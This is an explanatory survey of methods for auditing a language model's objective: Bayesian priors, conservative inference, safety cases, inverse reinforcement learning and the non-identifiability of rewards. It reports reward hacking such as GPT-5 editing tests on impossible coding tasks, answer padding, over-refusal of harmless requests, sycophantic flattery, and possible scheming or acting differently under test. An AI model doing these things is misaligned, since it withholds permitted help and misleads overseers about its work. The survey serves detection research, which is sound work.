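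Two auditors may start with different estimates, 1 and 50 per cent, of the probability that a model is not pursuing its specified objective. If both accept that a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16, one flag raises their estimates to 14 and 94 per cent, and a second, independent flag raises them to 72 and 99.6 per cent. Their estimates will eventually converge with strong evidence of different kinds, but not with more tests that share the same blind spot.

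Reporting the likelihood ratio separately from the prior lets readers apply their own prior. Auditors who disagree about the prior can then check whether the disagreement affects the decision. If a developer releases models only when the probability of a wrong objective is below 5 per cent, a clean result from the stronger audit is enough for anyone who started at 1 or 10 per cent, but not for someone who started at 50 per cent. Disagreements about sensitivity are easier to settle than disagreements about priors, because the auditors can test the audit on more models with known objectives.

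In the Delphi method, experts pool their judgements by giving estimates, seeing a summary of the others' answers and revising their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which played roles such as economist and policy analyst over up to five rounds. The panel assigned a 19 per cent probability to the objection that models scheme and get around fine-tuning. Repeating the exercise ten times gave a standard deviation of 5 points.

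This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that its estimates are correct. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. The panel's forecasts were better calibrated than those of Metaculus, an online forecasting community, on 100 questions whose answers had since become known, but nobody can yet score the panel's estimates about scheming this way.

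### Using only the part of the prior that can be justified

An auditor may be able to defend a few statements about the prior but not a complete distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an engineer who is 80 per cent confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 but has no precise view about the rates above or below that. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in a paper on software dependability, uses only the statements the assessor can defend. It applies Bayes' rule to every prior consistent with those statements and takes the least favourable result.

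The same idea works for the invented audit. Suppose the auditor can justify only that the prior probability of a wrong objective is at most 10 per cent, the sensitivity is at least 50 per cent and the false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent. After a clean result, the probability of a wrong objective is at most 5.5 per cent. If the auditor cannot rule out that the audit flags models with wrong and right objectives equally often, a clean result does not lower the limit below 10 per cent.

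For failure rates, the calculation relies on a result that Salako and Muhammad prove in general form: the worst prior concentrates the probability in each range at a single point. Say an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. The worst prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the rest just above 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

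0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ / (0.9 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 99.3 per cent.

If the assessor had been 90 per cent confident only in the claim itself, the worst-case prior would put all the probability just either side of the limit. The tests could not distinguish the two sides, so confidence would stay at 90 per cent. For the method to raise confidence, the assessor needs a justified belief that is stronger than the claim.

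Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop the assumption that tests are independent. Their model has one parameter for the failure rate and another for the probability that a failure follows a failure. If that probability is 1, a system either passes every test or fails every test. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it then has a 99.99 per cent chance of passing them all, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

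They then compared three imaginary assessors of a nuclear reactor's protection system. All three expected a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 on average, but they were 60, 63 and 83 per cent confident that the true rate was no higher than that. Each also gave a 5 per cent probability to test results being positively correlated. As the system passed more tests, each assessor's conservative confidence rose, peaked and eventually fell towards zero. It fell because the assessors had ruled out a perfect system. Even a very reliable system would eventually fail if its tests were independent, so an extremely long run of passes begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or the oracle is broken.

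The decline disappears if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults, because a faultless system passes every test. Confidence then levels off below certainty. Suppose the prior probability is 70 per cent for no faults and 5 per cent for positive correlation. In the worst case, that 5 per cent belongs to an unreliable system that passes every test, so confidence levels off at about 0.70/(0.70 + 0.05), or 93 per cent. Similarly, for the ten tests with a shared blind spot, confidence that the objective is sound levels off at 98.2 per cent, which is the prior probability of a sound objective divided by the combined prior probability of a sound objective and one in the blind spot.

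An analysis is conservative only for a particular claim, model and set of data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can either brake needlessly or miss a hazard. They show that if the log does not distinguish these two kinds of failure, even an analysis meant to be conservative can be dangerously optimistic. An audit that records only "failed" has a similar problem, because it does not distinguish flattery from honest misunderstanding.

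### Confidence in a safety case

Developers usually have to combine many kinds of evidence into one decision. A safety case is a structured argument that does this by breaking a claim such as "this model is safe to deploy" into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Barrett and colleagues examined how to attach probabilities to a safety case using Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the claim is that an AI system cannot help cyberattackers, but the method would also work for a claim about a model's objective.

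Under Assurance 2.0, people look for defeaters, or reasons to doubt some part of the argument, before they calculate anything. Suppose a developer claims that the assistant aims to help and cites its good results on a sycophancy test. A transcript in which the assistant praises a terrible business plan is a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence against the claim itself. Evidence that the judge was too lenient is an undermining defeater, because it is a reason to doubt the quality of the test results. The observation that an approval-seeking model would have done just as well is an undercutting defeater. It means that the results don't support the claim even if they are accurate, much like evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.

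Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. This rule prevents a large amount of favourable evidence from outweighing one serious counterexample. To resolve the defeater, the developer has to refute it, change the model or the argument, or show that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Because developers want their own case to succeed, Barrett et al. recommend that colleagues outside the team, and then external reviewers, search for further defeaters.

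Bayes' rule suggests that the effect of refuting a doubt about a model's objective depends on the auditor's prior. If the auditor had already allowed for the problem, ruling it out should raise confidence above its original level. If the auditor had never thought of it, confidence should fall when the doubt is raised, then recover to its original level when the doubt is refuted.

The last step is to assign probabilities. One part of the cyber argument claims that within seven days of a new kind of attack, the developer would detect it, revise the safety case and take the system offline. If confidence in these three steps is, for illustration, 48, 81 and 56 per cent, multiplying the figures gives 22 per cent. A more cautious method, which needs no assumption about how the steps are related, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts add up to more than 1, so confidence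 is zero. To reach 95 per cent for this small part of the argument, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of its seven components.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both treat all supporting claims alike. Multiplying confidences is right for the shutdown example, where every step must succeed and each confidence already assumes that the previous steps did, but wrong when two lines of evidence support the same claim in different ways. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence and a separate analysis of the code gives 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence is 99.5 per cent. Without that independence, two lines of evidence that each give 49 per cent confidence could together give anything from 49 per cent, if they address the same concerns, to 98 per cent,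 if they address entirely different ones.

### Objections to the numbers

Many practitioners distrust such figures. Of 19 people interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), 13 had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that a complicated judgement could be reduced to one number. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can mislead, and cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on quantitative risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals. Verbal assessments can also mislead. The Bay of Pigs invasion was assessed beforehand as having a "fair chance", which people interpreted in different ways.

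Auditors could instead count how many of the identified doubts they have resolved, say nine out of ten. This avoids false precision about probabilities, but the count does not measure how much each resolved doubt should increase confidence. Ten versions of the same concern would also count as ten separate doubts.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA raise a more technical objection. They examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. In one example, cutting confidence in the completeness of a list of hazards from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90 to 86.4 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject such an argument as unsound before anyone calculated a probability. That answers the example, but the outcome then depends mostly on the judgement of whoever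 decides whether an argument is sound.

Bloomfield and Rushby's new formulas can also produce odd results. In the example of testing and code analysis, they multiply the 99.5 per cent by a 90 per cent confidence that the two are sufficiently independent, and get 89.5 per cent. This is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, so adding favourable evidence has reduced confidence. Even if the analysis overlapped completely with the testing, the testing would still give 95 per cent, and a weighted average of the independent and overlapping cases is about 99 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby put less weight on the final figure than on comparisons, such as which doubt lowers confidence most and where further evidence would be worth gathering.

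## Inferring a reward function from a model's outputs

An auditor who cannot list every possible wrong objective can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to look for a reward function that would explain a model's responses. Sun and van der Schaar distinguish IRL from imitation learning, which reproduces an agent's behaviour without learning what reward might explain it. The simplest methods take pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from its baseline, and return a single best-fitting reward function.

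### Separating responses by a margin

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested in *Insights from the Inverse* whether inverse reinforcement learning could recover a known reward. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, to write less toxic text, using a reward from a classifier that scores text for toxicity. They then tried to reconstruct that reward from pairs of responses, each with a non-toxic response from the trained model and a toxic one from the baseline.

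The recovered reward for a response o has a simple form:

R(o) = w · h(o) + b.

Here h(o) is the list of numbers that the baseline model's network computes from the response. The researchers kept that network fixed and learned only the weights w and the constant b. For each pair, let x be the reward of the trained model's response minus the reward of the baseline's. The method minimises a loss of −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative. Ranking a pair correctly by 3 points therefore lowers the total loss by 3, while ranking it wrongly by 3 points raises the loss by 6. The main experiments used an even steeper penalty and required a minimum gap, or margin. The size of the scores means little, because multiplying w and b by ten widens every gap without changing any ranking.

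The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, though the paper's breakdown of errors on its test set implies about 75 and 85 per cent. Both sets of figures measure agreement with toxicity labels. Agreement with the known reward, which matters more in an audit, was 72 per cent for the larger model. In 14.6 per cent of the test cases, the recovered reward matched the label and the known reward did not. These cases are errors in an audit, even though they would be improvements in a toxicity filter, because the auditor wants the reward that shaped the model, including that reward's mistakes.

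The choice of training data may explain this. Joselowitz and colleagues used 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences, so they supplied the distinction that the method was supposed to discover. An auditor who does not know what training changed could not sort the responses this way.

Recovery failed when reinforcement learning had barely changed the model. After one such run, the reward recovered from the smaller model rated every test sentence non-toxic. It still agreed with the known reward on 64 per cent of the sentences, because the known reward also rated most of them non-toxic. The 72 per cent agreement in the successful case is therefore not far above what rating every sentence non-toxic would achieve.

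The team also used the recovered rewards to retrain the original models. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, the smaller model's rate of toxic responses fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the known reward. The larger model's rate fell only from 23.7 to 22.3 per cent, compared with 22.2 per cent under the known reward. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence, since almost any mild penalty on toxicity might have had such a small effect.

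Each of 60 rounds of IRL on the smaller model produced a reward function. Eight of these functions classified text about equally well, although some mainly penalized toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because it offers several interpretations of the model. But for an auditor who wants a single answer, it means the "best-fitting" reward depends partly on when training stops.

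### Concentrating on the difficult pairs

If the trained model's response is polite and the baseline's is an insult, many different reward functions will rank the two correctly, so the pair does little to distinguish between them. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou et al., 2025) therefore concentrates on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. Its reward is the sum of two parts, one trained on all the pairs and the other only on these failures. An ordinary pair adds nothing to the loss once the gap between its two scores reaches a set margin, and the margin is larger for failures. The method corrects clear errors first, then subtler ones.

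The team trained four models, with 135 million to 410 million weights, to be less toxic, and collected 20,000 pairs of responses for each. They always treated the trained model's response as the preferred one, without checking whether it was less toxic. On 10,000 labelled comments, the failure-aware method was right about 1,001 that standard IRL got wrong, and wrong about 457 that standard IRL got right. A model retrained on the reward recovered by the failure-aware method produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the known reward.

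The reward that classified better was less faithful to the known reward. Patel and colleagues measured faithfulness with STARC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences in scale and offset. On Pythia-410M, the rewards from standard IRL were 0.69 to 0.71 away from the known reward, while those from the versions that found their own failures were 0.82 to 0.85 away. The lowest distance in the results table, 0.63, belongs to a version that found failures using toxicity labels, which an auditor investigating an unknown objective would not have. This contradicts the paper's text, which attributes the lowest distance to a version that found its own failures.

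Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements on the failures leave fewer reward functions that fit the data, but the true reward may not be among them. If the true reward scores two responses almost equally, requiring a wide gap between their scores rules it out. The researchers acknowledge that their method may treat a real near-tie as an error, which could explain the larger distances.

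### Picking out the trained model's response

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, begin with a more specific behavioural model. Reinforcement learning on language models usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the baseline, so training maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over the trained model's responses and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the policy that does best under this trade-off:

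π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. This is the earlier formula for sycophancy, except that β now measures the penalty and so divides the reward.

Beigi and colleagues assume that the trained model follows this formula. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The baseline model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z(x) and gives

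R(A) − R(B) = β · ln[(0.8 / 0.5) / (0.2 / 0.5)] = β · ln 4 ≈ 1.39β.

An auditor who does not know β cannot tell a strong reward under a heavy penalty from a weak reward under a light one. Adding the same amount to both rewards also leaves the policy unchanged. If the baseline had already favoured A by 0.8 to 0.2, the difference in reward would be zero, so the method, like the betting test for behavioural shift, would miss any flattery that the baseline already had.

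Real prompts have far too many possible responses for anyone to calculate Z(x). Contrastive IRL avoids the calculation by turning the problem into a guessing game. The auditor mixes one response from the trained model with K responses from the baseline, four by default. A neural network gives each response a score, and the probability that response i came from the trained model is taken to be

exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ),

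with rewards measured in units of β. Training adjusts the network to make the right answer more probable. In the two-response example, if the candidates are A and B, a gap of ln 4 gives A a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The probability that the trained model wrote A and the baseline wrote B is proportional to 0.8 × 0.5, and the probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.2 × 0.5. The method needs only responses, so black-box access is enough, but the auditor must have access to the baseline as well as the trained model.

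The researchers tested the method by trying to recover five existing reward models, with Llama-2-7B as the baseline. They state in their introduction that the correlation with the known reward was at least 0.89 in every case, but their results table gives rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and linear correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. On average, the recovered and known rewards put 86 per cent of response pairs in the same order. The method also needs a lot of data, since the rank correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.79 when they used 5,000 pairs instead of 50,000.

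A recovered reward can correlate well with the original and still produce a different model when used for training, so the team trained new copies of the baseline on the recovered rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the copy's responses to the original trained model's in 45.8 to 49.2 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference. The baseline without this training won only 18.2 per cent. The output probabilities matched less closely than the win rates suggest. The KL divergence from the original trained model was 0.046 for the baseline and 0.024 for the copy, so about half of the difference remained.

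Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov and colleagues) trains a model on pairs of responses without building a separate reward. When Beigi and colleagues applied it to the same task, it reproduced the trained model slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6 per cent. Since a method that builds no separate reward can copy the model's behaviour, successful copying is weak evidence that the recovered reward is what the model pursues.

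### Splitting the reward into features

The recovered reward is itself a neural network with about 98 million weights, so it is no easier to read than any other network. Its last step, however, is a weighted sum of a list of internal numbers. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates this list as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The reward then splits in the same way:

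R ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c,

where fᵢ measures how active feature i is in a response and ωᵢ is the reward it adds per unit of activity. For any one response, most of the terms are zero. An auditor can see which features raised the score and interpret each one by reading the text that activates it most.

To find the features responsible for reward hacking, the method needs a set of responses already known to be hacked. It flags a feature if its average contribution to the reward on those responses is positive and more than 2 standard deviations above its usual contribution. For example, if a feature usually adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds an average of 0.6 on the hacked responses, the method flags it because 0.6 is 2.5 standard deviations above 0.1.

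For a model that had learned to pad its answers, this procedure flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped into elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, it flagged 19, including stock refusals and hedging. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged part of the reward scored a hacked response above a normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time. A simple rule of thumb did so 79 per cent of the time for padding, but only 58 and 63 per cent for the other two.

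The researchers then retrained the over-cautious model with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. This is better evidence than the classification results that the features are related to the model's over-caution, because penalising them changed what the model did.

### Looking for hacking that nobody has labelled

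The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, although Beigi and colleagues describe these patterns as discovered without telling it what to look for. They acknowledge that this requirement limits its use against unanticipated kinds of hacking. Suppose an auditor supplies only examples of padded answers, but the model has also learned to flatter. The method will not flag the flattery feature unless the padded answers happen to contain unusual amounts of flattery. It treats every unflagged feature as legitimate, so retraining on the resulting "clean reward" would continue to reward flattery.

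Splitting the reward into features requires no labels, so an auditor could read through all the features and might notice the flattery. Beigi and colleagues interpreted only the features they had flagged using labelled examples, so their results don't show how well reading every feature would work.

Other methods start with unlabelled data and leave the judgement until later. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of why a reward model preferred one response to another. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six potential hacking mechanisms, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Retraining reward models to resist these cues improved their results on two tests of bias, which suggests at least some of the mechanisms were real. The same search might work on a reward recovered by IRL, but the auditor would have to check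 that any flaw came from the model rather than from an error in the recovery.

*Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of actions and highlights those that are common in one group and rare in the other. The researchers applied it to GPT-5's actions on ordinary programming tasks and on impossible ones that it could pass only by cheating. The method separated several kinds of cheating, such as editing the tests and writing code for special cases. It needed no labelled examples of cheating, but the researchers had chosen tasks where they knew cheating would occur.

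*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups responses by the changes that each would cause in the model's weights during training, which requires white-box access. An expert then reads 16 responses from each group and labels them as hacking or not, without knowing what the loophole is. In the experiments, strong language models served as the expert and looked for suspicious patterns in the model's written reasoning, so they would probably miss hacking that left no visible trace there.

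### A reward exists for any change in behaviour

Even a perfect fit would not show that the model has an objective. Take any two policies that can produce the same responses, and define the reward as

R(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

The trained policy π maximises this reward exactly under the KL penalty. To see why, let q be any policy at all. Its average reward minus its penalty is

E_q[β · ln(π / π₀)] − β · E_q[ln(q / π₀)] = −β · KL(q ‖ π).

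A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best possible total is therefore zero, and only π achieves it.

In the two-response example, this reward is 0.47β for A and −0.92β for B. The trained policy's average reward is 0.19β and its penalty is 0.19β, for a total of zero. A policy that always chose A would have a reward of 0.47β and a penalty of 0.69β, for a total of −0.22β. The baseline has no penalty, but its average reward is −0.22β, so its total is also −0.22β. These values would be the same whether the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 came from training on a reward, imitating transcripts or random changes to the weights.

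In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out that this construction applies to any fine-tuned model. They calculated such rewards for Vicuna, which was trained to imitate conversations between users and ChatGPT, without any reward. Adding a small model's log ratio to a larger baseline's log probabilities still made the larger model behave more as though it had been fine-tuned itself. The log ratio is a good description of what fine-tuning changed, whether or not the training used a reward.

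IRL can also produce a reward from text sources that share no training history. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) train a small classifier to distinguish expert demonstrations from a model's own responses, then use its outputs as a reward to improve the model. The classifier only needs the two sources to differ in some consistent way, whether or not the experts were maximising anything.

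The log ratio can even favour responses that the model almost never gives. If training raises a response's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log ratio is about 6.9, far higher than the 0.47 for response A, yet users will almost never see it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the puzzle of finding a closed route that visits every point in a network once. The log ratio distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, but the model produced no correct routes.

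Razin and colleagues also found that these rewards depend heavily on exact wording. They trained log-ratio rewards and ordinary reward models on the same human preferences, and the log-ratio rewards were usually less accurate than the ordinary models on paraphrased or translated responses. Raising the reward of one response could leave the reward of a differently worded response with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. An auditor who read the log ratio directly might therefore mistake a preference for certain phrases for a preference for their meaning.

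A separate reward network, like the one in contrastive IRL, cannot represent every possible log ratio, so if it predicts well on new prompts, the change in behaviour must be regular enough for a fairly small network to learn. But that regularity could come from a habit. A model fine-tuned on British newspapers would yield a reward that is higher for "colour" than for "color", and the fit could be excellent. An auditor could use that reward to predict the model's spelling without supposing that the model was trying to achieve anything by it.

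## Why behaviour fits many objectives

A model's behaviour would fit many reward functions even if an auditor had unlimited data and knew that the model was pursuing one of them. Some of these reward functions differ only in their units, so confusing them does not affect the audit. Others reward different behaviour once the model's circumstances change, or represent opposite aims.

Most of the mathematics concerns agents that act in several steps. An agent in state s takes action a, moves to state s′ and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). It tries to maximise its total reward, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A chatbot's single answer is the simplest case, where the prompt is the state, the response is the action and there are no later steps.

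### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

If every outcome earns the same reward, the agent cannot make a mistake, so every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell recognised this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

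(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The inequality means that the agent never gains by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. A reward of zero in every state satisfies it, whatever the policy.

A constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do. But if the auditor assumes that agents choose noisily, with better actions more likely, an agent with a constant reward would choose at random. If a model reliably gives the same answer, that is then strong evidence against a constant reward.

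Rescaling causes less trouble. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policies are optimal. For example, subtracting 1 from rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states and then dividing by 3 gives the equivalent rewards 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Their result about adding a constant applies to agents that never stop acting. If an agent can end a task early, an extra point for every step gives it a reason to keep going.

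Potential shaping changes the rewards more drastically. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and replaces the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a coding agent has a discount rate of 0.9. It can submit a program at once for a reward of 4, or first write tests, which earns nothing, and then submit the program for a reward of 5. Testing first is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so it is the better choice. Now let Φ be 10 in the state where the tests exist, and 0 at the start and the end.

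| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Submit at once | 4 | 4 |
| Write tests | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Submit after testing | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

Testing first is now worth 9 + 0.9 × (−5) = 4.5, as before. The same happens in any task that ends in a state with a potential of zero. Adding up the rewards along a route cancels the potentials of the intermediate states, so the total changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This change is the same for every route from s₀, so the best route does not change.

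The shaped and original rewards lead to the same behaviour, so an auditor should not treat the individual numbers as separate desires. An auditor who read the shaped rewards one at a time might conclude that the agent enjoys writing tests and hates submitting tested code, while the original rewards suggest that it cares only about the finished program. When a chatbot gives a single answer, shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(x), from the reward of every response to prompt x, so the chatbot's answers cannot show whether it would rather receive one prompt than another.

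### What each kind of evidence leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) identified the changes to a reward function that various kinds of data cannot reveal. Their results assume unlimited data from one environment, so a real audit, which has limited data, will leave more uncertainty about the objective.

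| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
| Noisy choices in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and any change to moves that the agent can never reach |
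| Noisy comparisons of runs and fragments of runs | Only changes to impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of runs and fragments of runs | Changes to impossible moves, rescaling and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order |

An optimal coding agent always writes the tests first, whether submitting at once is worth 4, 0 or −1,000, so its behaviour doesn't show how close the two options are in value. An auditor can learn more from a noisy agent. The usual model of such an agent is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. With β = 1 and a gap of 0.5 between the two options, the agent tests first 62 per cent of the time, and an auditor who knows β can calculate the gap from that rate.

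Noisy choices still do not show which outcome of an action the agent values. Suppose a bold answer pleases an assistant's users half the time. One possible reward function gives 2 points if the user is pleased and 0 otherwise, and another gives 1 point either way, so the bold answer is worth 1 on average under both. If a cautious answer is worth 1.5 under both, assistants with these two reward functions behave identically, although only one cares about approval. On a website where bold answers please 90 per cent of users, the bold answer is worth 1.8 to the approval-seeker, which now favours it, but still only 1 to the other assistant.

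Comparisons can be more informative. An auditor could ask a model which of two transcripts it prefers, assuming its stated preferences and its actions reflect the same reward. Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much more the model prefers one option to the other. An error-free ranking of three outcomes would not show whether the model would prefer the middle one for certain to a coin toss between the best and the worst. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

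The ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the auditor's question. Noisy choices, for example, are enough to work out the optimal policy in the environment where the auditor observed them, but not to predict behaviour when actions have new consequences, as on the second website. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose consequences change, the reward functions that fit the old data can imply any average reward.

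### What more environments can settle

Changing the environment can also remove ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also place a smaller value on a square y along that path. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the observer learns that the agent values y and roughly how much compared with x.

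They also give a procedure that recovers the reward of every state to any precision. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states in each environment and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each environment halves the number of candidates, and a similar search finds the worst state. The agent then chooses between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which reveals the reward of that state, and can do this for all the states at once. With 1,000 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 27 environments.

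The calculation assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that the experimenter sees its complete policy, and that the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. Changing the walls of a maze gives the experimenter much less control. Even so, a single maze was inadequate in Amin and Singh's simulations. Rewards went up to 10, and the best single-maze method misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

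*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this work to several tasks. It notes that the ambiguity remains even when a person and a machine act together, if they share only one task.

Observing behaviour in more environments never rules out a constant reward or reveals the reward's scale. It also can't rule out potential shaping when rewards can depend on moves between states, because shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the same discount rate. Amin and Singh avoid the shaping problem by making rewards depend only on states. The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless, since reward functions that agree in every possible environment make the same predictions.

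An auditor can vary a language model's circumstances far more easily than a psychologist can rebuild a maze for a mouse. But the auditor has to assume that the model pursues the same objective in all these circumstances, which may be false if it recognises some of them as tests.

### Aims and competence

All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or makes only random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

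They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof takes p to be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Observing the agent in more environments does not help, because π already describes what the agent would do in every situation.

The same policy always has at least these explanations:

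- **A rational planner.** Let R_π give 1 point for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward then produces π.
- **An anti-rational planner.** Reverse the sign of every reward, and let the planner pick the action with the lowest one. The result is again π.
- **A planner with nothing to plan for.** Set every reward to zero and write the whole policy into the planner.

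Suppose the assistant praises a flawed business plan. It might be skilfully seeking approval, or seeking disapproval and failing. It might praise out of habit, with no aim at all. A more plausible alternative is that it wants to help but cannot tell that the plan is bad. Each of these explanations can fit every answer the assistant ever gives if the auditor can assume any planner, meaning any process that turns an objective into behaviour.

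### Why simplicity does not choose the right explanation

Scientists often deal with an excess of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. Anyone who has the policy can build the planner that ignores its reward, again with a short instruction. If c is the length of the longer instruction,

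K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c ≤ K(p, R) + 2c,

where p_π is the planner that always returns π. The explanation with zero reward is therefore nearly as simple as any explanation can be. The same argument works for the rational and anti-rational planners built from R_π.

Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish an aim from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward function R together explain the policy, so do −p and −R, where −p negates the reward it is given and then plans as p would. The second pair takes only two more minus signs to describe, so the pairs are about equally complex.

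Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation a sensible person would give is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains extra information about which actions were mistakes. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's aims would have to separate this bias from real preferences in every case. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it seems less convincing for a model that competently pursues a simple reward. The intended explanation of such a model might be about as short as the degenerate ones, but even then it would not be shorter.

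The results also depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the intended explanation could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to languages in which basic steps, such as reversing a sign, take little code. They also consider counting the program's running time, or requiring the planner and reward to be similarly complex, and find that neither solves the problem.

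### Whether modest assumptions are enough

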